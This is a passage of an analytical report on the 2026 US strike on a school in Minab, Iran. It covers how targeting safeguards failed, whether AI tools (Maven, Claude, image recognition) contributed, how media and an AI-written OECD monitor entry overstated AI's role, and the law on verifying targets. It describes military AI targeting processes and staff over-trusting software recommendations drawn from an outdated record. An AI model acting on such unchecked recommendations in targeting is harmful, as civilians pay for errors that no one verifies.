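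The United States had made a similar mistake before. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times reports that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that year that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". If the leaks are accurate, officers in 2026 again relied on a record that nobody had updated.

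After launch, there was little chance of correcting the error. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates its operators give it, so there was no pilot over Minab who might have seen children in the yard. It is not publicly known whether anyone was watching the site by drone or satellite that morning.

### The inquiry inside the Pentagon

The military understood the basic mistake quickly. After a significant strike, it normally carries out a three-stage "battle damage assessment". The first two stages establish basic facts, including whether the weapon hit the intended target and what damage it did. According to Cohen, both were finished within a week and indicated US responsibility. One source told CNN that officials knew "within days" how the mistake had happened, because it was "obviously old info".

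In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. CNN's sources said the Pentagon had still not ordered this review by early July, a delay they called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. One source blamed "damage control". A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the Pentagon later dismissed the agency's director.

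The formal investigation announced in March was meant to replace the third stage, and it needed to be independent of CENTCOM and of every agency that might have had a part in the strike. This requirement made some sense, since the DIA had supplied the faulty data and CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates, so either would have been judging its own work. The investigating general, who came from outside CENTCOM, submitted his findings in April, and CENTCOM then held on to them. The reason a US official gave CNN was that the failures went back years and needed further examination.

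Cohen's sources said that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what service members had told the investigators, although the information could have helped commanders still ordering strikes in Iran to avoid a similar mistake. By October, according to Crust News, Hegseth's advisers were telling staff to keep the report closed.

The table lists the failures in the order of the targeting process. "Strong" means that several news organisations had their own sources and that physical evidence is consistent with what those sources said. None of the entries is based on a published official finding.

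| Step | Safeguard | What failed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the site | The responsible agency updates the target record when a site changes | The record still listed the school building as military about ten years after its separation from the base | Strong |
| Correcting the record | Analysts' observations reach the official database | The 2019 note stayed in an unconnected tool, and later reviews did not lead to an update | Moderate: officials who spoke to Bloomberg; the senators' letters repeat press reports |
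| Nominating the target | Automatic warnings tell planners to recheck old intelligence | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings to save time | Moderate: three anonymous CNN sources, two of them on the motive |
| Checking the intelligence | Analysts compare recent images and may carry out formal vetting | Nobody caught the error; which checks took place is unclear | Weak: mostly inference from normal practice |
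| Protecting civilians | Specialists review targets and help compile no-strike lists | CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist reviewed the site | Moderate for the cuts and the missing review; inference that a full team would have caught the error |
| Matching a weapon | Planners estimate harm to civilians near the target | The estimate could not protect a school that the record treated as the target | Inference |
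| Approving the strike | Lawyers and a senior commander review the target | They apparently relied on the false label | Moderate that a senior officer approved it; inference about what the reviewers saw |
| Launching the missiles | Someone calls off the attack if the target proves to be civilian | Nobody stopped it | Strong that the strike went ahead; no public evidence on whether anyone was watching the site |

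## Whether artificial intelligence caused the error

The phrase "AI targeting error" can describe different events. A language model might have picked the school as a target, or image-recognition software might have misidentified it as a military building. The software might also have repeated an old record unchanged, or produced targets faster than people could check them. In 2026 people made all of these claims about Minab, while others replied that AI played no part. Each claim is about a different part of the targeting software, so testing them requires some knowledge of how that software works.

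### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, distinguishes the wider programme from the Maven Smart System, the platform that officers use. The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. If Palantir is right that the number doubles every six months, the platform had about 80,000 a year later.

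Maven's basic function is to combine information from many sources on one map, a process engineers call data fusion. In 2024 CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources. Analysts used to search separate systems, sometimes carrying printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who helped found the project, said that his people had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Combining records doesn't correct them, so if a database wrongly lists a building as military, the map can show it as military too.

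A second function is computer vision, in which software trained on many example images looks for objects in new ones. It draws a yellow box around each possible target it finds in a satellite picture or drone video, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. Computer vision is most useful for things that move or that nobody has found yet, such as a missile launcher hidden overnight.

Maven also manages lists of targets. According to the Arms Control Association, commanders can ask for all targets of one type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reports that the system finds possible targets by comparing public information with classified sources, probably including the DIA's databases. A former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence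 to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that the intelligence agencies build their target databases on Maven. Specialists designate buildings years in advance, he said, and an entry might then go unexamined until someone considers a strike.

To work out which unit is best placed to attack a target, the software compares how far away each one is, how much fuel it needs and how soon it could strike. The user can order the attack and watch the result on the same screen.

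Combining these steps saves a lot of labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the cell matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour, but the comparison is of output and staff numbers and does not include a rate of mistaken targets.

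The newest part is Claude, a large language model: software that learns from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents and write. Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that they would bring it to classified networks. In Maven, Claude works through a Palantir product that lets officers ask questions in ordinary language. A former Maven technology chief said that language models can also search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time.

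Accounts differ on how close Claude comes to choosing targets. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Defense One calls it an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps other parts of Maven work together and does not directly recommend targets. But Air Force Times reports that it ranked targets by importance "semi-autonomously" and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The accounts may differ partly because some writers attribute the whole system's output to Claude. Maven was already fusing data and detecting objects before it had a language model, so its outputs do not necessarily involve Claude.

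### Did Claude choose the school?

The suspicion about Claude began with a report on the war as a whole. In the first days, The Wall Street Journal reported that CENTCOM had used the model for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Olson (2026) quoted this description on 4 March in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, thought the military had most likely accessed Claude through Palantir. "Target identification" could mean proposing buildings to bomb or searching intelligence reports for the places they mention.

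Many people assumed the first meaning. Futurism wrote that the military had used Claude to "select targets", and added that the Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny that AI had a role in the school strike. On the US radio programme Science Friday, the journalist Karen Hao said that Claude had identified around 1,000 targets and that language models are inaccurate and make things up. She then said that news of a school bombing had followed, but offered no evidence that the model was wrong about this school.

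The meaning of the 1,000 figure also changed as people repeated it. CSIS gives it as the number of targets US forces struck in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Air Force Times, drawing partly on The Washington Post, wrote that the software had generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates, which enabled the military to hit more than 1,000 targets. Hao and The Decoder described the 1,000 as targets that Claude itself had identified or suggested. Since the United States had been collecting Iranian targets for decades, many of the sites it hit that day were probably on file before Claude existed.

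The dates are the best evidence that Claude did not invent the target. The DIA's information about the compound was at least seven years old, and more than ten by CNN's account. Claude reached the classified networks no earlier than late 2024, so the false label was there first. *What happens when an AI hallucination leads to bombing an elementary school?*, a post by Altfield on a personal blog, suggested by analogy with Israel's use of AI in Gaza that the error was a "hallucination", a plausible statement that a language model makes up without any basis in its data. The label's age also counts against this theory, because the label had once been correct and nobody had changed it.

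Claude could still have had a smaller role, such as summarising the file on the compound or helping to rank the compound against other sites. If it drafted a legal justification for the strike, that document would have relied on the same false label, and its fluent prose might have made the target look better checked than it was. This is speculation, as none of the leaks describes anything Claude wrote about Minab.

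### Did image recognition misread the building?

Peter Asaro raised the possibility that AI caused the error in Geneva on Wednesday 4 March, on the sidelines of the UN talks. Asaro teaches at The New School in New York and is vice chair of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In an AFP story that Malay Mail ran on 6 March, he worried that "the system actually reached some conclusion that... the school was a threat". He also listed more ordinary explanations, including old data, a database error and a missile that fell short. He thought it likely that the United States and Israel had used AI to find targets, because the planning phase seemed short and there were many targets, but he did not claim to know what had happened at the school.

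According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times repeated these figures in March 2026. They seem to support the idea of misrecognition, but CSIS writes that the system has, by all accounts, improved dramatically since 2024.

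Even if the figures were current, they would show very little about Minab. They measure how well software recognises objects in pictures, and nobody has reported that such software classified this building. Planners did not get all of the first day's 1,000 targets from image recognition, so the figures do not mean that 40 per cent of those targets were wrong. The figures also don't show whether missing real targets or flagging harmless objects was the more common mistake. By the same figures, human analysts were wrong about one time in six, and even an analyst who identifies objects well might get a building's use wrong, because a school and an office block can look much alike from above.

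The same article also gives figures for an experimental Air Force program, not Maven. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson said that this software had been right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. He attributed the errors to training on the wrong data. This is a good reason not to rely on a program's confidence score, but it isn't evidence about a building that intelligence staff had already labelled.

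Albergotti's sources gave a more direct reason to doubt the theory. They said that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which people select in advance from intelligence and satellite pictures. The military did not need image recognition to classify the building, because the record already included a classification.

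According to The New Arab, one of CNN's sources said a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site, but the finding never reached the database. This may be another description of the analyst's 2019 note, which was also in a separate tool. But if the software itself detected the new walls, the image analysis was correct and the military failed to use the result.

### Did the software pass on an old record?

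This explanation appeared as early as 6 March, when This Week in Worcester, a local news site in Massachusetts, published a story about a possible AI error. The user apolloartemis linked to the story on the discussion site Hacker News, in *AI Error May Have Contributed to Girl's School Bombing in Iran*, and a reader there quoted its key passage. According to the passage, "the immediate theory" was that an AI program had included the school's position because of "older, archived intelligence", but the logic behind the launch and who had authorised it were unclear.

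Defense One mentions one of the site's sources, a Defense Department logistics programmer who said that the department had increasingly used a Claude-based system over the past year. Someone in that job could know about the department's growing use of Claude without knowing how CENTCOM picked its targets. Five days later, The New York Times reported on the DIA's false label, confirming the theory's claim about old intelligence but not that an AI program had acted on it.

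In September, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that the Maven software then recommended it for attack on the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM staff had trusted these recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack.

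This is the strongest evidence that AI was involved, and it comes from people closer to the inquiry than anyone who spoke publicly in March. But "recommended" could mean that a trained model weighed the compound against other sites and gave it a high score, or that an officer asked for every Revolutionary Guard naval facility and received a list that included the school. Ordinary database software could have produced such a list decades ago, and few people would have called it AI.

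It also isn't obvious that Maven malfunctioned. A system designed to return military sites is working as designed when it returns a school that its records list as one. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that former officials thought AI systems in the war had largely performed as programmed. The better criticism is that the designers did not ask for a feature that searched for signs of civilian use near every proposed target. Maven can draw on public information, and such a feature might have found the school, which had a website and appeared in business listings. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so don't get them.

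The warnings that commanders bypassed make it harder to blame the error simply on too much trust in the machine. If Maven issued them, which no one has confirmed, the software passed on the old record together with a warning about it. Commanders may have trusted the platform's recommendations but learned to treat its warnings as routine. Or senior commanders may have bypassed the warnings, and the staff who worked from the resulting list may never have seen them.

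### Did speed leave people too little time?

Critics objected to the speed of AI targeting before anyone had evidence linking it to the Minab strike. On 3 March, Fortune (2026) quoted Craig Jones, a Newcastle University lecturer who wrote a book on military lawyers, saying that AI recommended targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought". On 11 March, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, presented that speed as an advantage, saying that AI tools could go through vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could decide "faster than the enemy can react".

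Defense One then applied the argument to the school, reasoning that because CENTCOM had apparently failed to check the DIA's data, the speed of targeting must have overwhelmed its ability to do so. The conclusion doesn't follow from that alone, because staff with plenty of time can also skip a check if they think another agency has already done it. Bloomberg's September account supports the argument better, because its sources described both the excessive confidence in Maven and the reduction of work on target lists from hours to minutes.

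Some invented numbers show how much depends on when the checking takes place. This is an illustration and not an estimate of what CENTCOM did. Suppose that:

- US forces attack 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the real figure;
- 20 people review the targets, the size of the Army's exercise cell, because CENTCOM's number is not public;
- each reviewer works 12 hours and handles one target at a time;
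- 1 per cent of the records are wrong, a rate chosen only for simplicity.

The reviewers have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or about 14 minutes per target. Ten of the 1,000 targets have bad records. If the reviewers catch eight of them, US forces still attack two wrong places.

Fourteen minutes is very little time to read a file, assess the intelligence and consider the law, though it might be enough to open a recent picture and see children in a playground. The command would need 84 reviewers to give each target a full hour on the same day. Alternatively, the same 20 people could start four weeks before the war and, working every day, have nearly seven hours per target. They would still start with the 10 bad records, and the extra time would help only if they used it to look for a school.

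The last calculation is the more relevant one for Minab. The compound was a fixed site that the military had known about for years, so nobody had to discover and check it on the morning of 28 February. But analysts had not finished updating the old records when the war began. If planners approved records faster than analysts could correct them, speed mattered even though this building had been on file for a decade.

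A low error rate also produces more errors when there are more targets. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. At the illustrative rate of 1 per cent, about 130 would have had bad records. The average was roughly 340 targets a day, so the first day was about three times as busy as the rest of the period. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". The military might therefore have lost little by holding back some unchecked fixed sites in February, though commanders also wanted to hit as much as possible while they could still surprise the enemy.

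It is harder to say how much of this was due to AI. Pentagon leaders demanded the targets, and the software made it feasible to supply them. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies that older methods would have allowed about 100 strikes. If the compound had not been among those 100, the strike would not have happened without Maven's speed. But the naval base was an early priority, so it might have been on even a much shorter list.

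Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He was describing AI-assisted targeting in general. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House said approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Extra time alone would not solve that problem, because someone who trusts the list too much may not use the time to question it.

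### Did AI play no part at all?

Officials made the first denial, a qualified one, on 11 March. Speaking anonymously about preliminary findings, they told The New York Times that the mistake was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and was probably human error in wartime. Gizmodo reported this as a response to the widespread speculation about AI. When The Washington Post asked the same week whether AI had been involved, CENTCOM declined to comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

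Albergotti made the broadest case in an article a week later, arguing that human analysts had missed subtle changes in the satellite pictures and public information about the school, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. His sources included former military officials who explained how the United States normally picks targets, so much of what they said was about what would normally have happened at Minab. They gave a good reason to doubt that AI discovered the target, but they could not rule out that it helped recommend the site from an existing list.

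The claim that AI would have caught the mistake is also speculative. Software can compare two pictures quickly, but somebody has to give it both pictures and act on the result. CENTCOM seems to find the idea persuasive. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, it responded to the strike by tightening its targeting procedures and using AI more to verify intelligence. That could help with old records, but it could also give officers another machine output that they trust too much.

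Livingstone reported that Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, thought the missiles had almost certainly hit the coordinates they were given. Matviyuk had no inside knowledge, but the investigations have since supported him. His other explanation, that the main problem was the school's closeness to a military site, now seems less convincing because the school building was itself the target.

Others objected to blaming AI because it seemed to excuse people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's 8 March column *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* argued that the debate about AI obscured the responsibility of the Americans who had started and fought the war. This argument is about who is to blame, so one can accept it and still think that software contributed to the mistake.

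On 26 March The Guardian published an essay by Kevin Baker under the headline "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing". Defense One cites it to show that militaries have been trying to find targets faster than an enemy can respond since at least the Vietnam War and Cold War nuclear planning. On this view, the strike is part of that long effort, and Claude is a recent and minor addition to it. This history makes AI a less novel explanation for the error, but it doesn't rule out Maven as a cause, since the Pentagon built Maven to continue the same effort.

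People can make this kind of mistake without AI, as the CIA did in Belgrade in 1999. O'Connor also mentions the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. An old record and hurried officers are therefore not in themselves signs that AI was involved.

The evidence supports "no part" well if the phrase means that AI did not originate the false label, but Bloomberg's September report contradicts it if it means that AI had no influence on the strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argued in July that the public's question, whether an AI system had mistaken the school for a military target, was too narrow. It proposed looking at AI as one part of a larger system of people, data and software. This approach fits the Minab evidence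 better than blaming either a person or a machine, although it makes it easy to call almost any failure in the process an AI failure.

### How a theory became a finding

The reports of early March were mostly careful about what was not known, but retellings were often less careful. AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing* described as "findings" what This Week in Worcester had called a "theory". Another aggregator, Feedbagel, carried the story as apolloartemis's *AI System Error Likely Caused U.S. Missile Strike on Iranian Girls' School*, with a summary stating that an AI system had probably supplied the inaccurate information.

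*The algorithm's fatal flaw*, from the Indian broadcaster Zee News, shows the same change within a single page. Zee News asked in the headline whether an AI error was responsible, but the picture caption described the article as a look "inside the AI failure" that had destroyed the school. The introduction mentioned a failure of "autonomous targeting systems", which nobody had shown to be involved.

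Some outlets drew no conclusion but still presented a misleading choice. After The New York Times had reported the preliminary findings, Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* asked whether the mistake was human error or had come from Anthropic, whose quarrel with the Pentagon was already in the news. This left out the possibility that people had relied on software that relied on an old record. In a letter of 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the better question of whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it.

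The claim also appears in an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor uses AI to write its summaries. Its entry *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* states that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused a fatal targeting error. But it classifies the event as a "hazard", the monitor's term for a possible future harm, on the grounds that no direct harm has occurred.

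The six articles listed under the entry explain the contradiction. They date from 18 and 19 March, and most are Italian-language stories about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and other AI companies' policies. According to the monitor's notes, only one, a commentary on red lines for AI, describes a fatal targeting error. The software apparently grouped this commentary with stories on other subjects, then wrote a summary that matched the commentary and a classification that matched the other stories.

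A second entry from June, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), is more cautious about the facts but gives a stronger classification. It acknowledges "uncertainty about the exact use" of Claude, yet calls the event an AI incident because the model was reportedly involved in a military operation that killed children. By that standard, any program in use during the operation could be implicated. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view, but people who count incidents by category may never see the warning.

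Specialists were also confused about AI's role. In May the Arms Control Association wrote that it was unclear whether AI had played a role at Minab. In the next sentence it cited CENTCOM's preliminary assessment as saying that the site had been added to "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". But the officials who described the preliminary findings to The New York Times had called new technology an unlikely cause.

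Bloomberg's report then gave the AI story a firmer basis, but it was soon exaggerated again. On 19 September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gave a fair summary that listed reliance on AI-assisted targeting as one of several contributing causes. The next day Erfan published a similar list under a headline in which the Pentagon "Blames AI", although the Pentagon had not publicly blamed anything. Officials had described an unpublished review, and they had mentioned flawed intelligence and staff cuts as well as AI.

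On 25 September Mathrubhumi (2026), a newspaper in the Indian state of Kerala, went further than Bloomberg's sources, who had said that people trusted Maven too much. Its Malayalam headline called AI a villain too and said that Maven had made the mistake, and the page's English title attributed the strike to "Outdated Intel & AI Errors". Overreliance doesn't require an AI error, because staff who accept a correct recommendation without checking it have also trusted the software too much. The recommendation at Minab was wrong, but as far as anyone has reported, the cause was an error in the record.

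In October David Petraeus, a retired US general and former CIA director, said he believed AI had helped with the targeting and a person had made the final decision. That is consistent with Bloomberg's account, but it was his own assessment, not a disclosure from the inquiry. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. Three facts would settle most of the remaining dispute: how Maven came to recommend the site, whether the officer who approved the strike saw a warning about old intelligence, and how long anyone spent looking at the target.

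## The legal duty to verify a target and who answers for a failure

The duty to verify a target comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It applies to everyone who plans or decides on an attack, including the staff who prepare a strike and the officer who approves it. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilians nor a civilian object. The same article requires the other precautions outlined earlier, including constant care to spare civilians.

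The United States and Iran both signed the Protocol, but neither has ratified it. The duty still binds them as customary international law, the rules that states follow because they accept a legal obligation to do so. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, treats Article 57 as binding custom. The US government accepts at least the core of the duty. In an August report on civilian casualties, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, listed "feasible precautions in planning and conducting attacks" among the requirements of the law of war. The disagreement is over how much checking the duty requires in practice.

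### What was feasible at Minab

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher at LMU Munich, explains in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that what is feasible depends on the available information, the time for checking and the technical means. Staff planning a missile strike on a naval base can check far more than soldiers under fire from a house can before they shoot back.

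All three factors count against the United States. It could get recent satellite pictures, the site was fixed, and it chose the day the war began. Gbele cites the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, who pointed out that journalists had identified the school from open sources, which makes it hard to believe that the military could not. Just Security adds that nothing prevented US forces from observing the area, and that using data years out of date is difficult to reconcile with a duty to do "everything feasible".

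The best reply is that checking thousands of buildings is hard, and that before the strike planners had a long list and no reason to single out the building that turned out to be a school. But the length of the list was also a choice, since strikes on unchecked fixed sites could have waited. The law does not specify how much military advantage a commander must give up to make time for a check, and honest lawyers will disagree about that in closer cases than this one.

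Commanders who attack from a distance usually have to rely on intelligence from others. They may do so, but must still assess its reliability. According to Gbele, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes prosecutor in 2000 also expected commanders to set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and to use the available technical means to identify targets properly. On that reading, years of neglecting a target database are part of the legal problem, even if everyone worked diligently in the last week before the war.

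Under US military doctrine, according to Just Security, targeting officers are also supposed to keep data current and review intelligence from all sources, and may not simply accept an existing database label. The DIA supports this work, but CENTCOM's targeting officers, lawyers and commanders share responsibility for the result.

The DIA apparently had its own rule that staff had to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. Taylor Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey, writing for Opinio Juris in July, cite a former DIA analyst who described the rule in a Sky documentary. Even if the Minab data was only seven years old, the lowest reported figure, it would have missed at least one such review. But the analyst also said the agency had fully developed only a small fraction of its potential targets in Iran, so the rule may not have covered this site. He said he and his colleagues had repeatedly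 warned senior staff about the backlog, but the leadership considered the state of the database acceptable.

Article 52 of the Protocol also requires attackers to presume that a school, or any other building normally used for civilian purposes, is not supporting military action if there is doubt. Just Security points to a similar presumption in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual. The presumption only helps if someone has a doubt, and planners who read "military" in the record and never learned that there was a school had no reason to apply it. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence needed rechecking. Those warnings were a reason to doubt the record but not specifically to suspect a school, so they are stronger evidence of a failure to verify than of a breach of the presumption.

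### Mistake, negligence and recklessness

Not every violation of the law of war is a war crime, as Rona (2026) emphasised in *The Iranian School Strike* a month after the attack. For example, the Third Geneva Convention requires prisoner-of-war camps to have canteens that sell soap and tobacco. Failing to provide one is a violation, but nobody would go to prison for it. When an attack kills civilians, the difference between a violation and a crime usually depends on what the people responsible knew and intended.

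| State of mind | What it could look like at a site such as Minab | Violation? | War crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable mistake | Staff check recent pictures and other sources, but nothing reveals the building's new use | No, on the US view | No |
| Negligence | An officer fails to notice that the record is old, although a careful officer would have | Yes | Generally no |
| Recklessness | An officer realises that the building may now be civilian and approves the strike without a check | Yes | Disputed |
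| Intent | An officer knows that the building is a working school and attacks it anyway | Yes | Yes |

The first row depends on the US view because lawyers disagree about whether an attack made in honest error is lawful. Just Security describes the obligation as objective, meaning that the target must actually be military. The United States adds a good-faith test, under which an attack is lawful if the attacker reasonably believed the target was military. An officer who sincerely believes a label he should have checked fails that test because he has not acted reasonably.

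Failing to verify a target is also a violation, whatever the missiles hit. If US forces had skipped every check and the building had still been a Revolutionary Guard headquarters, they would have breached Article 57 without harming any civilians. This partly explains why Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) could conclude on 12 March, the day after the first leaks, that the strike was a violation and not "a blameless mistake". The use of outdated data was enough for that conclusion, even though nobody outside the military yet knew who had seen what.

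The dispute over recklessness is harder to settle because it depends on which body of law applies. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally", and its general rule requires intent and knowledge. Just Security concluded in March that a mistake caused by an outdated database fell well short of this standard if nobody in the chain knew about the school. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a broader test. In convicting Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo, it held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes attacking them recklessly, but not negligently. Human Rights Watch also counts reckless violations as war crimes, and Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argued in April that the Minab strike may be criminal if recklessness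 led to it.

Others disagree about what the law is or should be. Cox (2020), a retired US Army lawyer, argued in *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* that recklessness should not be enough for a war crime. *"Mistakes" in War* (2024) discusses legal responsibility for recklessness as a possible reform, which suggests that the existing law is at best unclear.

Both discuss an attack that shows how the United States has handled such cases. In October 2015 an American gunship killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US commander told the Senate it was a mistake. According to Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016), the military disciplined 16 people administratively and charged nobody with a crime. Human Rights Watch's Asia policy director called the lack of charges "inexplicable", because prosecutors had previously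 brought war crimes cases over reckless acts.

Courts rarely have direct evidence of what an officer was thinking, so they infer it from conduct. Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed for the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), explained that a failure to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thought the failures at Minab were so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be difficult to argue that those responsible had not at least accepted the risk. Her conclusion went further than the evidence available in March, because recklessness requires that someone actually saw the risk, and an obvious mistake shows only that someone should have. The first public evidence that someone had seen it came in July, when CNN reported the bypassed warnings.

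### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September the UN fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. Investigators use this standard to decide whether a case deserves further action, and it requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. The mission's three members are independent lawyers, chaired by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that they used satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. They also interviewed 73 people, but these interviews were for the whole report, which deals at length with Iran's crackdown on protesters.

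The mission counted seven points of detonation across the school and the base, with direct hits on the centre of the school. The first missile struck the lower floor and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission therefore rejected the explanations that a missile had gone astray or that the damage was collateral from an attack on the base. It also found that the school was clearly identifiable as a civilian building and that there was no evidence of military use.

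The UN mission considered state of mind last and concluded that the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in Reuters' account in The Jerusalem Post, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target to be more than negligence. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes another passage, in which the mission equated acting "wilfully" with recklessness, as the Yugoslavia tribunal had done.

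The mission called the crime launching an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians. This is a war crime under customary law, but the Rome Statute does not list it separately, which partly explains how the mission could find a probable war crime where Just Security had seen little chance of a conviction. The label does not fit the facts well. Under the Protocol, an attack not directed at a specific military objective is indiscriminate only if it is also likely to strike military and civilian objects without distinction. The school was not a military objective, but two accurate missiles aimed at a single building look more like an attack on a civilian object, for which some courts would require proof of intent.

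The evidence of awareness is weaker than the evidence about the missiles. In a passage Anzalone quotes, the mission relied on "credible civil society organizations" agreeing that poor verification was the most likely explanation. That supports a finding of carelessness, but it doesn't show what anyone at CENTCOM realised. The mission also referred to what "the US" was aware of. A state can be held responsible for what its employees collectively knew, but a criminal court has to identify a person. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 may have had no say in the strike, and the officer who approved it may never have heard of the analyst's note.

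Reuters also reported that, according to the mission, the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. This detail does not appear in the leaked accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry. If the mission is right, the strike may have seemed urgent because the commander could leave. Someone would also have considered the site shortly before the attack, which would make the failure to look at a current picture harder to excuse.

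Not all specialists who favour investigating such attacks were persuaded. Two days after publication, Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticised the mission's legal reasoning, although it called the account of Iran's human rights violations painstaking. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

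The US government rejected the finding without discussing its reasoning. According to AP, a White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility because the United States had left the Human Rights Council. Trump's earlier statement that nobody had attacked the school on purpose does not answer the charge either, since an attacker can be reckless without intending to hit a school.

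### The case for a reasonable error

A lawyer defending the officers would start by pointing out that the site's label came from the agency responsible for such information and had once been correct. No public evidence shows that anyone who approved the strike knew a school was there. Armed forces divide up the work of checking targets because no commander could personally re-examine every one. The warnings about old intelligence may have been too common to draw attention to this site.

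The defence could also ask people to wait for the evidence. Trumbull (2026) argued in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law cannot give the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. The lawfulness of an attack depends on what the attackers knew and what checks they could have made, and information about both is usually classified. In the Minab case, the Pentagon itself has caused much of the delay.

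This defence is strongest for people near the end of the process. A lawyer who saw a file that described a naval facility and contained no warning may have made a reasonable mistake. The defence is much weaker for a senior officer who, according to CNN's sources, received the warning and bypassed it to save time. That officer may have honestly believed the label, but that belief would be hard to call reasonable when a new image could have tested it. Whether the officer was reckless or only negligent depends on whether he understood that some sites in the old records might now be civilian buildings. The public evidence is therefore stronger for a violation by the United States than for a war crime by any particular person.

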